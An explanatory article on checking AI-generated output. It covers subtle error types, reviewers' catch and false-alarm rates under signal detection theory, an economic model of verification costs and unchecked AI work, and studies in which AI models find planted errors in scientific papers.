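# Checking AI output: whether it becomes the scarce human skill, and how reviewers are trained to catch subtle errors

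## What checking AI output involves and how it is measured

Checking AI output means deciding whether to use, change or reject text, code or analysis that an AI system has produced. The person who decides is the reviewer. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), organisations require a reviewer who answers for the output and has the authority to overturn it, for legal and reputational reasons. Subtle errors make the work hard because they leave the output fluent and plausible, so finding them takes comparison with a source, a calculation or knowledge of the subject. As drafts become easier to produce, economists and others disagree about whether the ability to find such errors will become the scarce human skill.

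### From suspicion to correction

In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten clinical pharmacists acted out interviews about patients' medicines and filmed them through smart glasses. A version of Google's Gemini model then turned each recording into a structured list of the medicines, with their strength, directions and the reason for taking them. The model also received its draft back, with the video and an instruction to find and correct any errors. One of the finished records still lists a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg.

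A pharmacist who has to sign that record must first suspect an error, and little in the record suggests one. Tablets of both strengths exist, and nearly all of the twenty or so other entries in a typical record are right. When a reviewer does become suspicious, the cue may have little to do with the error. Researchers at GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, examined four reports by the consultancy PwC Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). One tell-tale sign was a statistic on traffic accidents that appeared three times in two pages, each time with a footnote to a different source. The statistic was genuine, but the odd footnoting suggested that no person had written the passage in the ordinary way, and many of the reports' citations did turn out to be faulty.

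A reviewer can suspect that a document contains errors without being able to locate them. The same is true of AI checkers, which are AI systems that look for errors in work made by people or other AI systems. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compared prompts with and without the expected number of errors. When the prompt included the number, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised its score for counting errors from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for marking the right places stayed at 0.20. A checker that reports the correct number of errors may therefore have found none of them. The gap between counting and locating is not fixed, since one of the four models compared, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got much better at locating errors once it had the count.

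Confirming means checking a source. Menz and colleagues' system supplied screenshots of the medicine labels and a transcript, and the right label is enough to answer the question about the tablet. But the source can also be wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two AI scribes (software that drafts a clinical note from the recorded conversation) documented simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. A reviewer can't catch these errors by comparing the note with the interpreter's English, because both contain the same mistakes.

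Correcting is the last step and the only one that changes the text, so it is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor measure of the other steps. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe in the summer of 2024. The vendor's log for 960 notes showed that the physicians had left 14.9% of them unchanged. An unchanged note could mean that the physician read a sound draft carefully or never read it at all. Sound drafts were common; when the physicians rated 356 notes, they had no concerns about 68% of them.

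### Kinds of subtle error

The comparison a reviewer has to make depends on the kind of error. A reviewer can catch a wrong detail, such as the 160 mg, by comparing the output with the source. Physicians in the Davis pilot found electrocardiogram results labeled as an echocardiogram, and a spouse's anxiety medicine listed in the patient's note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of such software, describes a transcription tool that changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes.

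To catch an invented source, a reviewer has to look outside the document. A quick search exposes some of them. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian province that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, and specialists may well be less suspicious of a name they recognize. Some of the PwC footnotes are harder to catch because they led to real pages, so a reviewer has to read the page to discover that the evidence is not there. The same problem occurs when the system is given the documents. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers to questions about supplied documents contained a hallucination (content that a model makes up), and one of these was a claim entirely absent from the document cited for it.

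An inference can be faulty even when every fact behind it is right. One note in the Davis pilot linked the patient's reported history to an incorrect diagnosis, and the physician gave this error the pilot's highest rating for potential harm. Comparing the note with the transcript line by line may not expose such a mistake. The reviewer has to redo the reasoning, which requires medical knowledge.

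An accurate answer to the wrong question can pass all of these tests. Suppose a manager asks which customers left last year and receives an accurate list of customers whose contracts ended, some of whom renewed. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) lists misinterpretation of the question as a separate error type, and the seven categories of medical error in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* include failure to follow instructions, including implicit ones. Reviewers can catch this kind of error only by checking the answer against the original request, which they may never have seen if someone else wrote it.

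A reader can confirm every sentence of a note against the transcript and still miss what the note leaves out. As O'Kane and colleagues observe, the task is to recognise what is absent, so the reviewer has to work from the source to the draft, or know what a document of this sort ought to contain. This also affects how researchers count errors. One pair of figures in the review gives hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the note (1.47%) and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcript (3.45%), because a missing sentence cannot be counted in the note. In the Davis pilot, omissions were the most common fault, found in 18% of the rated notes, against 11.5% for hallucinations.

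Omissions can be easier to notice in output with fixed fields than in fluent prose, which has no fields to leave empty. Menz and colleagues' system had to fill a fixed set of fields. When the researchers removed the video and left only the sound, omissions rose from 10 to 358, because people seldom read a label aloud in full. But each omission left a field empty or marked unknown, where a pharmacist could see it.

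### Catch rate, false alarms and the threshold

The error rate is the share of machine outputs that contain an error before review. It depends on what counts as an output and what counts as an error. In the medication study, 46 of the 2,160 entries were wrong, about 2%, but those entries came from 100 records, so as many as 46% of the records could have contained an error. BBC journalists graded AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, and Nieman Lab reported in 2025 that 51% of the answers had significant issues of some form, while 19% introduced factual errors.

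A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors in the output that the reviewer finds. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches whoever uses the output.

Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain an error. The reviewer catches 35 of the faulty drafts and misses 15, but also flags 95 of the 950 sound drafts. Even this fairly able reviewer is therefore right on only 35 of 130 flags, or 27%. Among the 870 drafts that pass, 1.7% contain an error, down from 5% before the review.

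Accuracy alone is a bad measure of how well someone checks. The reviewer in the example judges 890 of the 1,000 drafts correctly. Someone who approves every draft without reading it judges 950 correctly but catches none of the 50 that contain errors.

Signal detection theory explains why the catch rate, too, is misleading on its own. Psychologists and engineers use the theory to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. They search for cues to a problem, and a poor interface, too little time, or lapses of attention or training can make them miss those cues. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out the basic version of the theory, which applies to a reviewer as follows. Every draft leaves an impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Faulty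 drafts leave a stronger impression on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, and the theory represents them as two bell curves of equal width. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The reviewer also has a threshold and flags every draft whose impression exceeds it.

The catch rate is then the part of the faulty curve that lies above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the part of the sound curve that lies above it. Lowering the threshold increases both. Sensitivity can be recovered from the two rates together:

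d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For 70% and 10% this gives 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. The table applies that one sensitivity to the same 1,000 drafts at three thresholds, with rounded figures.

| Threshold for flagging | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors escaped | Sound drafts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
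|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 2% | 20 | 30 | 19 | 51% |
| Middle | 70% | 10% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| Low | 90% | 30% | 45 | 5 | 285 | 14% |

A reviewer can thus go from catching 40% of errors to catching 90% without getting any better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones. Flagging every draft would bring the catch rate to 100%. A higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence that a training course or new tool works unless the change in false alarms is also reported.

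*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is (here, a faulty draft) and how much good or harm each outcome does. If 5% of drafts are faulty and a needless flag does as much harm as an escaped error, the reviewer should flag only when the impression is at least 19 times likelier to come from a faulty draft than from a sound one. If an escaped error does 19 times as much harm as a needless flag, that ratio drops to one, and the reviewer in the example should accept a false alarm rate of 18% to catch about 82% of the errors. Thresholds can also move without anyone choosing to change them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI tool may shift how much evidence its users demand, and that the usual measures of accuracy and reliance don't reveal the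 shift.

Two people checking the same work can reach quite different results. For *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students independently checked 198 AI outputs drawn from equity research reports. One judged 157 fully correct and the other 182, so the measured error rate was 21% or 8% depending on the checker. The researchers describe one student as more conservative, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether she was stricter or better at spotting errors.

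Measuring the share of errors a reviewer catches requires knowing which outputs were faulty, and in ordinary work nobody knows this. Errors that reviewers miss come to light late, if at all. By late March 2025 the news company Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI-written article summaries that year, according to Talking Biz News' *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*; in one case the article had the timing of a tariff announcement right, but the summary gave a wrong date for a broader tariff action. Bloomberg said in The Washington Times (2025) that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. Neither number can be used to calculate a catch rate, because neither includes the faulty summaries that editors stopped before publication. The same problem arises with human writing. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) uses newspapers' printed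 corrections as its record of errors that survived proofreading, but this record omits errors that no reader noticed. One way around the problem is to plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewer finds.

### Three questions and four positions

Arguments about the value of checking tend to mix three questions: whether checking limits output, whether it is well paid, and whether people do it well. The first depends on hours. If each flag takes ten minutes to resolve, the middle threshold in the table takes about 22 hours per 1,000 drafts and the low one 55, on top of the reading. A firm that can generate drafts faster than its reviewers can clear them has a bottleneck. Pay depends on how many people could do the work and on whether the employer can tell a good reviewer from a bad one, which is difficult for a firm that never learns its catch rate. A task may therefore hold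 up everything behind it and still pay poorly. How well people check depends on their sensitivity and threshold, which can't be inferred from the length of the queue or the wage.

The central claim in the dispute is that, as AI makes drafts easy to produce, people who can tell good output from output that only looks good become more valuable. Some who reject this claim expect AI to take over the checking as it did the drafting. Others hold that subject expertise is the scarce skill, so employers will compete for domain experts rather than people trained to detect AI failures, the two kinds of overseer in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The remaining position is that people are unreliable checkers, both because automation leaves them monitoring work that suits them badly, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983, and because of automation bias, the tendency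 to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

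## The case that checking becomes the scarce human skill

When the price of a good falls, people usually buy more of its complements, the goods they use with it. Cheaper cars, for example, increase the demand for petrol. The case that checking becomes scarce treats drafts and checks as complements. If AI makes drafts almost free, and nobody can safely use a draft without a check, firms will want far more checks. If the number of capable reviewers grows slowly, an hour of a reviewer's time then becomes more valuable.

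The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb made an earlier version of this argument about judgement, describing AI as a source of cheap predictions. A forecast can give the chance of rain on a wedding day, but the couple must still decide how much they would mind getting wet. Cheaper forecasts lead to more such decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes how Agrawal and his co-authors later distinguished the ability to notice opportunities for improvement from the ability to recognise the best action in the circumstances, and concluded that flexible human judgement becomes more valuable as AI tools improve.

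Catalini and colleagues doubt that judgement will remain unique to humans. They expect AI agents, which plan and act with little instruction, to learn to notice opportunities and choose actions themselves. People would then run short of time to check the agents' work. A manager who can recognise good work may have time to check one agent's output, but not that of a hundred agents running at once.

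### How the 2026 model works

The model expresses the complementarity with a standard production function:

E = N^(1−α) × M^α

In this model, E is the economy's effective labour, and N is the steering and checking that people do, measured as their hours multiplied by their experience. M is work with measurable results, whether people or AI systems do it. An extra unit of N adds (1−α)(M/N)^α to E, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of M. If α is one half, quadrupling M while N stays the same doubles what an extra unit of N adds. M includes AI work only where people can afford to verify it, so AI drafts that nobody can check add nothing to E.

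Whether a firm automates a task depends on the cost to automate:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

A task is complex when the quality of its result depends on many variables, some of them hard to measure. More computing power makes these variables easier to measure, and so does more knowledge, including public science and a firm's private data.

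Whether the firm checks the result depends on the cost to verify:

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ reviewer's experience

The time until the outcome of a piece of work is known ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that the computer rejects to years for an investment in a new company. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as part of the cost of checking because someone has to answer for the work until then. Experience lowers this cost because experts can often anticipate the outcome, but experts also charge more. If a reviewer has twice the experience but earns three times the wage, the check costs one and a half times as much.

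A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay. These two conditions divide work into four regimes. The everyday examples in the table do not come from the paper.

| Regime | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Low | Affordable | Entering receipts in a spreadsheet whose total must match the bank statement |
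| Runaway Risk Zone | Low | Too high | Drafting a will whose flaws may surface only decades later |
| Human Artisan Zone | High | Affordable | Repairing a leaking tap, which either drips afterwards or doesn't |
| Pure Tacit Zone | High | Too high | Comforting a grieving friend |

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone, which are those that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. For example, if AI can do 70 of 100 tasks cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 40 are in both groups, then the verifiable share is 40% and the measurability gap is 20 percentage points.

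The gap understates the danger in this example. AI can cheaply do 30 tasks that are too expensive to check, but the gap subtracts the ten tasks that people can check and AI can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the gap can even be negative. They still use it to measure the danger because they expect AI eventually to do nearly every task cheaply, when the gap will equal the share of tasks that nobody can afford to check.

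They expect the gap to widen. Computing power and data keep making automation cheaper, while people build up experience slowly and have fewer chances to do so as AI takes over junior work. The paper also uses the cost to verify to explain which AI products succeeded first. Chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code all produce output that a person can check in seconds. Output from agents that work for longer on higher-stakes tasks can't be checked as quickly.

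Catalini and colleagues expect people to earn a premium for checking in the Runaway Risk Zone, where experts look for hidden risks and accept liability for what they approve. In the Safe Industrial Zone, they expect AI to do the checking as well as the work, and wages to fall to the cost of computing. They also class any check that a program can run, such as a software test, as ordinary measurable work, so the scarce skill is limited to checking that nobody has yet automated.

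### Why firms may leave output unchecked

A firm that can't afford to check AI output can still use it, and this may be the profitable choice. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 contracts drafted by AI. Checking them all would cost $50,000 and catch 20 errors that would otherwise do $10,000 of damage each. If the firm had to pay for all $200,000 of damage, checking would leave it $150,000 better off. But if its customers bear 80% of the damage, checking would save the firm only $40,000, which is less than the checks cost. The firm does better to send the contracts out unchecked, although this leaves the firm and its customers together $150,000 worse off than if it had checked them.

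In the formal version, a firm chooses the verification budget that minimises the total of what it spends on checks and what it pays for damage. It checks more when courts, insurers or customers make it pay for more of the damage. It also checks more when it runs more agents, because more is at stake. It checks less when the AI is better, because it expects fewer failures.

Catalini and colleagues call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, an externality being a cost that falls on outsiders. They calculate it as

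harm = (1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of AI labour

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. The verifiable share here refers only to tasks that AI performs. In the example with 100 tasks, 30 of the 70 automated tasks go unchecked, or 43%. If alignment is 0.9, the harm is equivalent to about 4% of the AI labour in use.

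Much of this harm appears late, which makes it easy to ignore. One of the paper's examples is a program that passes every functional test but contains a security weakness deep in the code it depends on. The firm records faster development now and discovers the weakness only when something triggers it. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, reports that AI now produces more code than any individual can realistically audit, and that firms often release it anyway. Careful firms may also lose business to careless ones, because buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked have little reason to pay extra for the checks.

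### The ceiling on speed-up

Firms that do check everything face a limit on how much time AI can save them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives it as follows. A task takes H minutes without AI. With AI, the worker spends P minutes specifying the task, L minutes waiting for the draft and V minutes checking it. Any repairs take further time. The total is therefore at least P + L + V, and

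speed-up ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole job.

If a task takes 90 minutes without AI, and with AI it takes 5 minutes to specify the task and wait for the draft and 10 to check it, the work can go at most 90 ÷ 15 = 6 times as fast. Eliminating the time spent specifying and waiting would raise that limit to 9, as would halving the checking time. If one draft in five also needs 20 minutes of repair, the average time per task rises from 15 to 19 minutes and the speed-up falls to 4.7.

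The same figures show why a reviewer's time might become more valuable. Without AI, the worker completes two-thirds of a task per hour. At the ceiling, the worker completes four tasks per hour, and checking takes up 40 of the 60 minutes. Each minute a better reviewer saves now allows more output than it did when drafting took most of the day.

Skipping the check is also tempting, because it would raise the apparent speed-up from 6 to 18. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who looks only at time taken will prefer the second analyst, whose errors someone else will have to find and correct.

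GDPval, a test of AI models on professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, provides an early measurement of how long checking takes compared with doing the work. According to Lijo, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the tasks in one part of the test, and reviewing a finished piece of work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders rated its draft better than the expert's work 39% of the time.

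OpenAI's researchers used these times to model an expert who requests a draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft is unsatisfactory. If 39% of drafts pass, the expert spends 4.5 + 109 minutes requesting and reviewing a draft for every task, and another 404 minutes on 61% of tasks. That averages about 360 minutes per task, a speed-up of 1.12. An expert who keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one passes needs about 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

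Both figures depend on how good GPT-5 was in 2025, but the maximum speed-up depends mainly on how long the expert takes to review a draft. Even if every draft passed, each task would still take 113.5 minutes, so the speed-up could not exceed 3.56 times. Instant drafts would raise this limit only to 3.7. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that comparison leaves out review time.

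The researchers calculated the GDPval figures from measured times because nobody timed experts using the whole workflow. They substituted graders' times for reviewers' times and assumed that review catches every unsatisfactory draft. A reviewer who has to sign the work might take longer than a grader, and one with a reliable checklist might be quicker.

### What Catalini and colleagues advise

If checking limits what a firm can safely produce, the firm should increase automation only as fast as it can verify the results. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to measure the share of AI work that someone has meaningfully checked, log failures, and find errors sooner. They also advise keeping checking independent of production, because a checker who relies on the same data and assumptions will tend to make the same mistakes.

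Some proponents of this view particularly value records of rejected work. A finished contract shows an AI system what a contract looks like, which general models will learn from other sources. A lawyer's corrections to a draft, or a senior engineer's reasons for blocking a release, show what a firm must not accept. Competitors can't find this information in public data. Established firms in regulated industries have decades of it, though much of it still has to be converted into a form software can use.

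They recommend structuring the whole organisation as what they call an AI sandwich. People at the top set the firm's goals and limit how the agents may pursue them, the agents do the work, and experts at the bottom look for hidden risks and accept liability on the firm's behalf. The firm charges for the risk as well as the work, with a higher premium for tasks that are harder to verify.

Their advice to workers follows from the four regimes. People whose work is cheap both to automate and to verify should leave it. Others should practise on simulated cases with rapid feedback, and experts should build their own scoring guides and monitoring tools so they can check more per hour. They also recommend that workers keep a record of their decisions and outcomes that an employer can verify, since a good record is evidence that they can be trusted to answer for an AI system's work. Some people may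 do better in work that customers value because a person does it, such as live theatre.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, links professional success to steering AI and verifying its outputs, which it distinguishes from the ability to verify them manually. A worker who follows this advice would design checks, decide which results need attention, and read only some of the output, rather than try to become a faster proofreader.

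### Does scarcity lead to better pay?

Catalini and colleagues derive their results from assumptions and do not estimate the model's quantities from data, so the model doesn't establish that the economy works this way. The gap widens largely because of how they define the two costs. Computing power lowers the cost to automate but does not appear in the basic formula for the cost to verify. They consider using AI to check AI, which would lower the cost to verify, but they assume that shared blind spots would make these checks unreliable.

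The model assumes that unchecked work adds nothing to useful output, which also favours the paper's conclusion. But if 5% of drafts contain an error, 95% of unchecked drafts are sound, and someone who wants ideas for a birthday speech can use them without much risk. Even for more serious work, checking is worthwhile only if errors are common enough or harmful enough.

Lijo offers a way to calculate when that is so. He assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking at a faulty draft is equally likely to find the error in each further minute. The best time to spend checking is then

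V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error, q is the error rate and q† is the error rate below which checking no longer pays. If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and missing it costs 600, q† is about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10% the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft. At 1% the reviewer should spend less than one.

Better AI can therefore raise the maximum speed-up by making shorter checks sensible, but how much depends on the stakes. If a missed error wastes 60,000 minutes instead of 600, the same formula gives 35 minutes of checking at an error rate of 10% and still gives 24 at 1%. The argument that checking will remain a bottleneck is much stronger for bridge designs than for routine memos. A firm must also check many drafts before it can safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%,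 it would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Even where checking remains a bottleneck, reviewers may not earn more. The core model takes wages as given, and the paper only sketches how pay would adjust. Under the model's production function, if each input is paid what its last unit adds, steering and checking together always receive a fixed share of total output, 1 − α, however cheap drafting becomes. Reviewers as a group would then earn more only if total output grew, and each would earn less if their numbers grew faster than output.

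The amount a firm will pay for checking sets another limit. Suppose a check takes a reviewer two hours and the firm will pay up to $200 for it. The firm will hire a reviewer at $90 an hour, but at $110 it will release the work unchecked. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to less checking instead of higher pay. Catalini and colleagues recognise this danger, and they expect firms to hire expert reviewers mainly where liability or regulation makes failure expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence.

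In those industries, much of the gain may not go to the reviewer. The authors expect the largest profits to go to firms that own reliable data, can prove where their output came from, or have enough capital to insure it. Catalini told Murray that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit". In February 2026, for example, the AI voice company ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent after obtaining a certificate that involved testing the agent in simulated attacks. The certificate gave insurers a basis for pricing the risk.

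Catalini and colleagues expect average expertise to lose value, because firms can replace it with AI. A small number of experts may still do very well, because a firm can apply their decisions across many agents. Catalini and colleagues list three kinds of work in which people still have an advantage, and rank verifying AI output as the most vulnerable. They expect specialists who validate output to be among the first workers AI displaces, because every correction these specialists make can become training data for the system that replaces them.

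## The case that machines will do the checking

If AI systems can learn from reviewers' corrections, checking may not stay scarce for long. A developer can measure how many planted errors a model finds and use the results to train a better one. Checking would then become part of the measurable work that, in Catalini and colleagues' economic model, gets cheaper with computing power. Firms would still want many more checks as drafts become cheaper, but machines would do the checking.

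In 2024 OpenAI described an early AI checker called CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote criticisms of ChatGPT's code. To create training examples, trainers inserted bugs into code and wrote the criticisms they would have wanted to see. CriticGPT found bugs that people had missed, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Scientific papers were harder to check. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction, and no model scored above about 21%.

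AI checkers now work on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI-26 used one on all 22,977 main-track submissions. Such systems also find errors in work that people have already approved. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used one to count mistakes in published AI papers. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that the average at the NeurIPS conference rose from 3.8 objective errors per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The same article reports that, in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to another conference, ICML 2026, 35% said Google's checking tool had identified errors in their manuscripts.

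### Fifteen models and 607 reviewers

In a 2008 study of training for journal reviewers, 607 reviewers assessed three reports of clinical trials. They didn't know that the reports contained planted errors of method, such as a faulty way of randomly assigning patients to treatments. On average they found 27% of the errors. In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) in which 15 AI models were given the same test. According to Geekweek, a Polish technology site, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, and the weakest found more than half. None of the models had special training in assessing medical papers.

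The models might have seen the old papers, or discussions of them, during training. Rust's team therefore ran a second test, without internet access, on 58 trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training had ended. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, on the Russian science site N+1, that the second set contained the same 14 types of error as the first. The best model caught 99% of the errors. A review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes on average, depending on the model.

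The gap between 27% and 96% exaggerates the difference in ability, because the two groups had different tasks. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error. A reviewer who finds that a trial didn't assign patients at random can recommend rejection and stop reading. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the journal *Science* that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The models also had the benefit of modern guidelines for clinical trials, some of which few researchers followed in 2008.

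Different thresholds for reporting an error could also explain part of the gap. When the models read papers with no planted errors, they reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases. A catch rate of 96% with a false alarm rate of 29% gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 2.3. A person with the same sensitivity would catch only 27% of errors if their threshold were high enough that they wrongly flagged just 0.2% of sound items. Without the 2008 reviewers' false alarm rate, we can't tell how far this describes them. The models' false alarm rate is also uncertain, because published papers contain real flaws and some of the models' criticisms may be right. The articles came from leading medical journals, and the models most often criticised them for drawing conclusions that the results didn't sufficiently support.

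The human figure is also an average for a single reviewer, but journals usually ask two or three. If three reviewers each caught 27% of the errors independently, together they would catch 61%. Reviewers also vary widely. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment in which researchers planted nine significant errors in trial manuscripts. Reviewers found three on average, but nearly a quarter found one or none.

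Even with these allowances, Rust's results are strong evidence that ordinary peer review lets through many errors a current model would catch. They are much weaker evidence of how well a person would do if asked to find every error and given the time.

### Planted errors in other fields

Clinical trials suit AI checkers because their methods follow strict conventions, which makes departures easy to look for. AI checkers have caught a smaller share of errors in other fields, although those tests also used older models. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. His first set of errors proved too easy, so he made a harder one by deleting text as well as altering it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 errors, for about 30 cents per paper. The weakest of the eleven systems tested, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30.

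Pooling the eleven systems' findings raised the total to 93, though running the same model again added nothing. All seven remaining errors were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they reported only the results that suited them, but none of the systems flagged the omission.

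Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the 71 errors GPT-5.5 caught are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and systems that commented more generally caught more. Together, the systems caught 93 errors and made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Many of these comments may be correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but nobody checked them.

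Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did look for false flags. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also gave each system a clean copy of every paper. The table shows some of their astrophysics results. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies and always fetches the papers a manuscript cites. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs. The last column gives the share of flags on clean copies that were clearly false, which is a different measure from the false alarm rate.

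| System and instructions | Citation errors caught | Numerical errors caught | Mathematical errors caught | All errors caught | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 11.9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5, short list of error types | 28.9% | 88.9% | 90.5% | 68.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 61.3% | 3.4% |
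| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 61.0% | 3.5% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |

A firm that buys an AI checker could therefore get a catch rate of 12% or 71%, depending on the model and how the firm sets it up. Giving GPT-5.5 a short list of error types raised its catch rate by about eight percentage points but doubled the share of false flags, much as lowering the threshold for flagging an error would. Instructions can also change how a system works. Claude Code wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers when it had the detailed instructions, but when it had only the single sentence, it wrote none and caught only 28.8% of the errors.

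Citations were the weakest area. A checker usually has to read a source to catch a misquotation of it, and Claude Code never did, although it could fetch papers. Skepthical, which had to read the sources, caught far more of these errors than any other system. On the machine-learning papers, several systems caught more than half of the citation errors without opening the sources, partly because the models had already learned that literature well. A firm working in an obscure field can expect results more like those for astrophysics.

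AI models also decided whether each system had found each error. They did the same in Litvak's test and in Rust's, where the two judges and the winning model all came from Anthropic. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether their judges favoured models from the same company and found no sign of it. One of the researchers also made 132 of the decisions for a single paper without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the models on 127. In the other five, the models had wrongly counted an error as found. AI judges may therefore slightly overstate how many errors AI checkers find, but probably not by enough to change the overall results.

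### How good are the criticisms?

Kim and colleagues assessed the quality of the criticisms in AI reviews, rather than whether a checker finds planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from people and some from AI models. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, important and supported by sufficient evidence.

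GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported 60% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The two other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, did about as well as that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. One reason may be that the researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, which encouraged leaving out trivial points, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine.

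The scientists' comments revealed 16 recurring weaknesses in the models that the human reviewers didn't share. Three of these weaknesses accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of the conventions of narrow subfields, lost track of material spread across long papers and their supplements, and treated minor issues as serious ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI checkers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

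Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University reach a more radical conclusion, even though they run a service that pays people to review draft papers. They took 134 human reviews from the service and had Claude Opus write a matching review for each. According to Inside Higher Ed, a second model, GPT-5.5, rated the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors read ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

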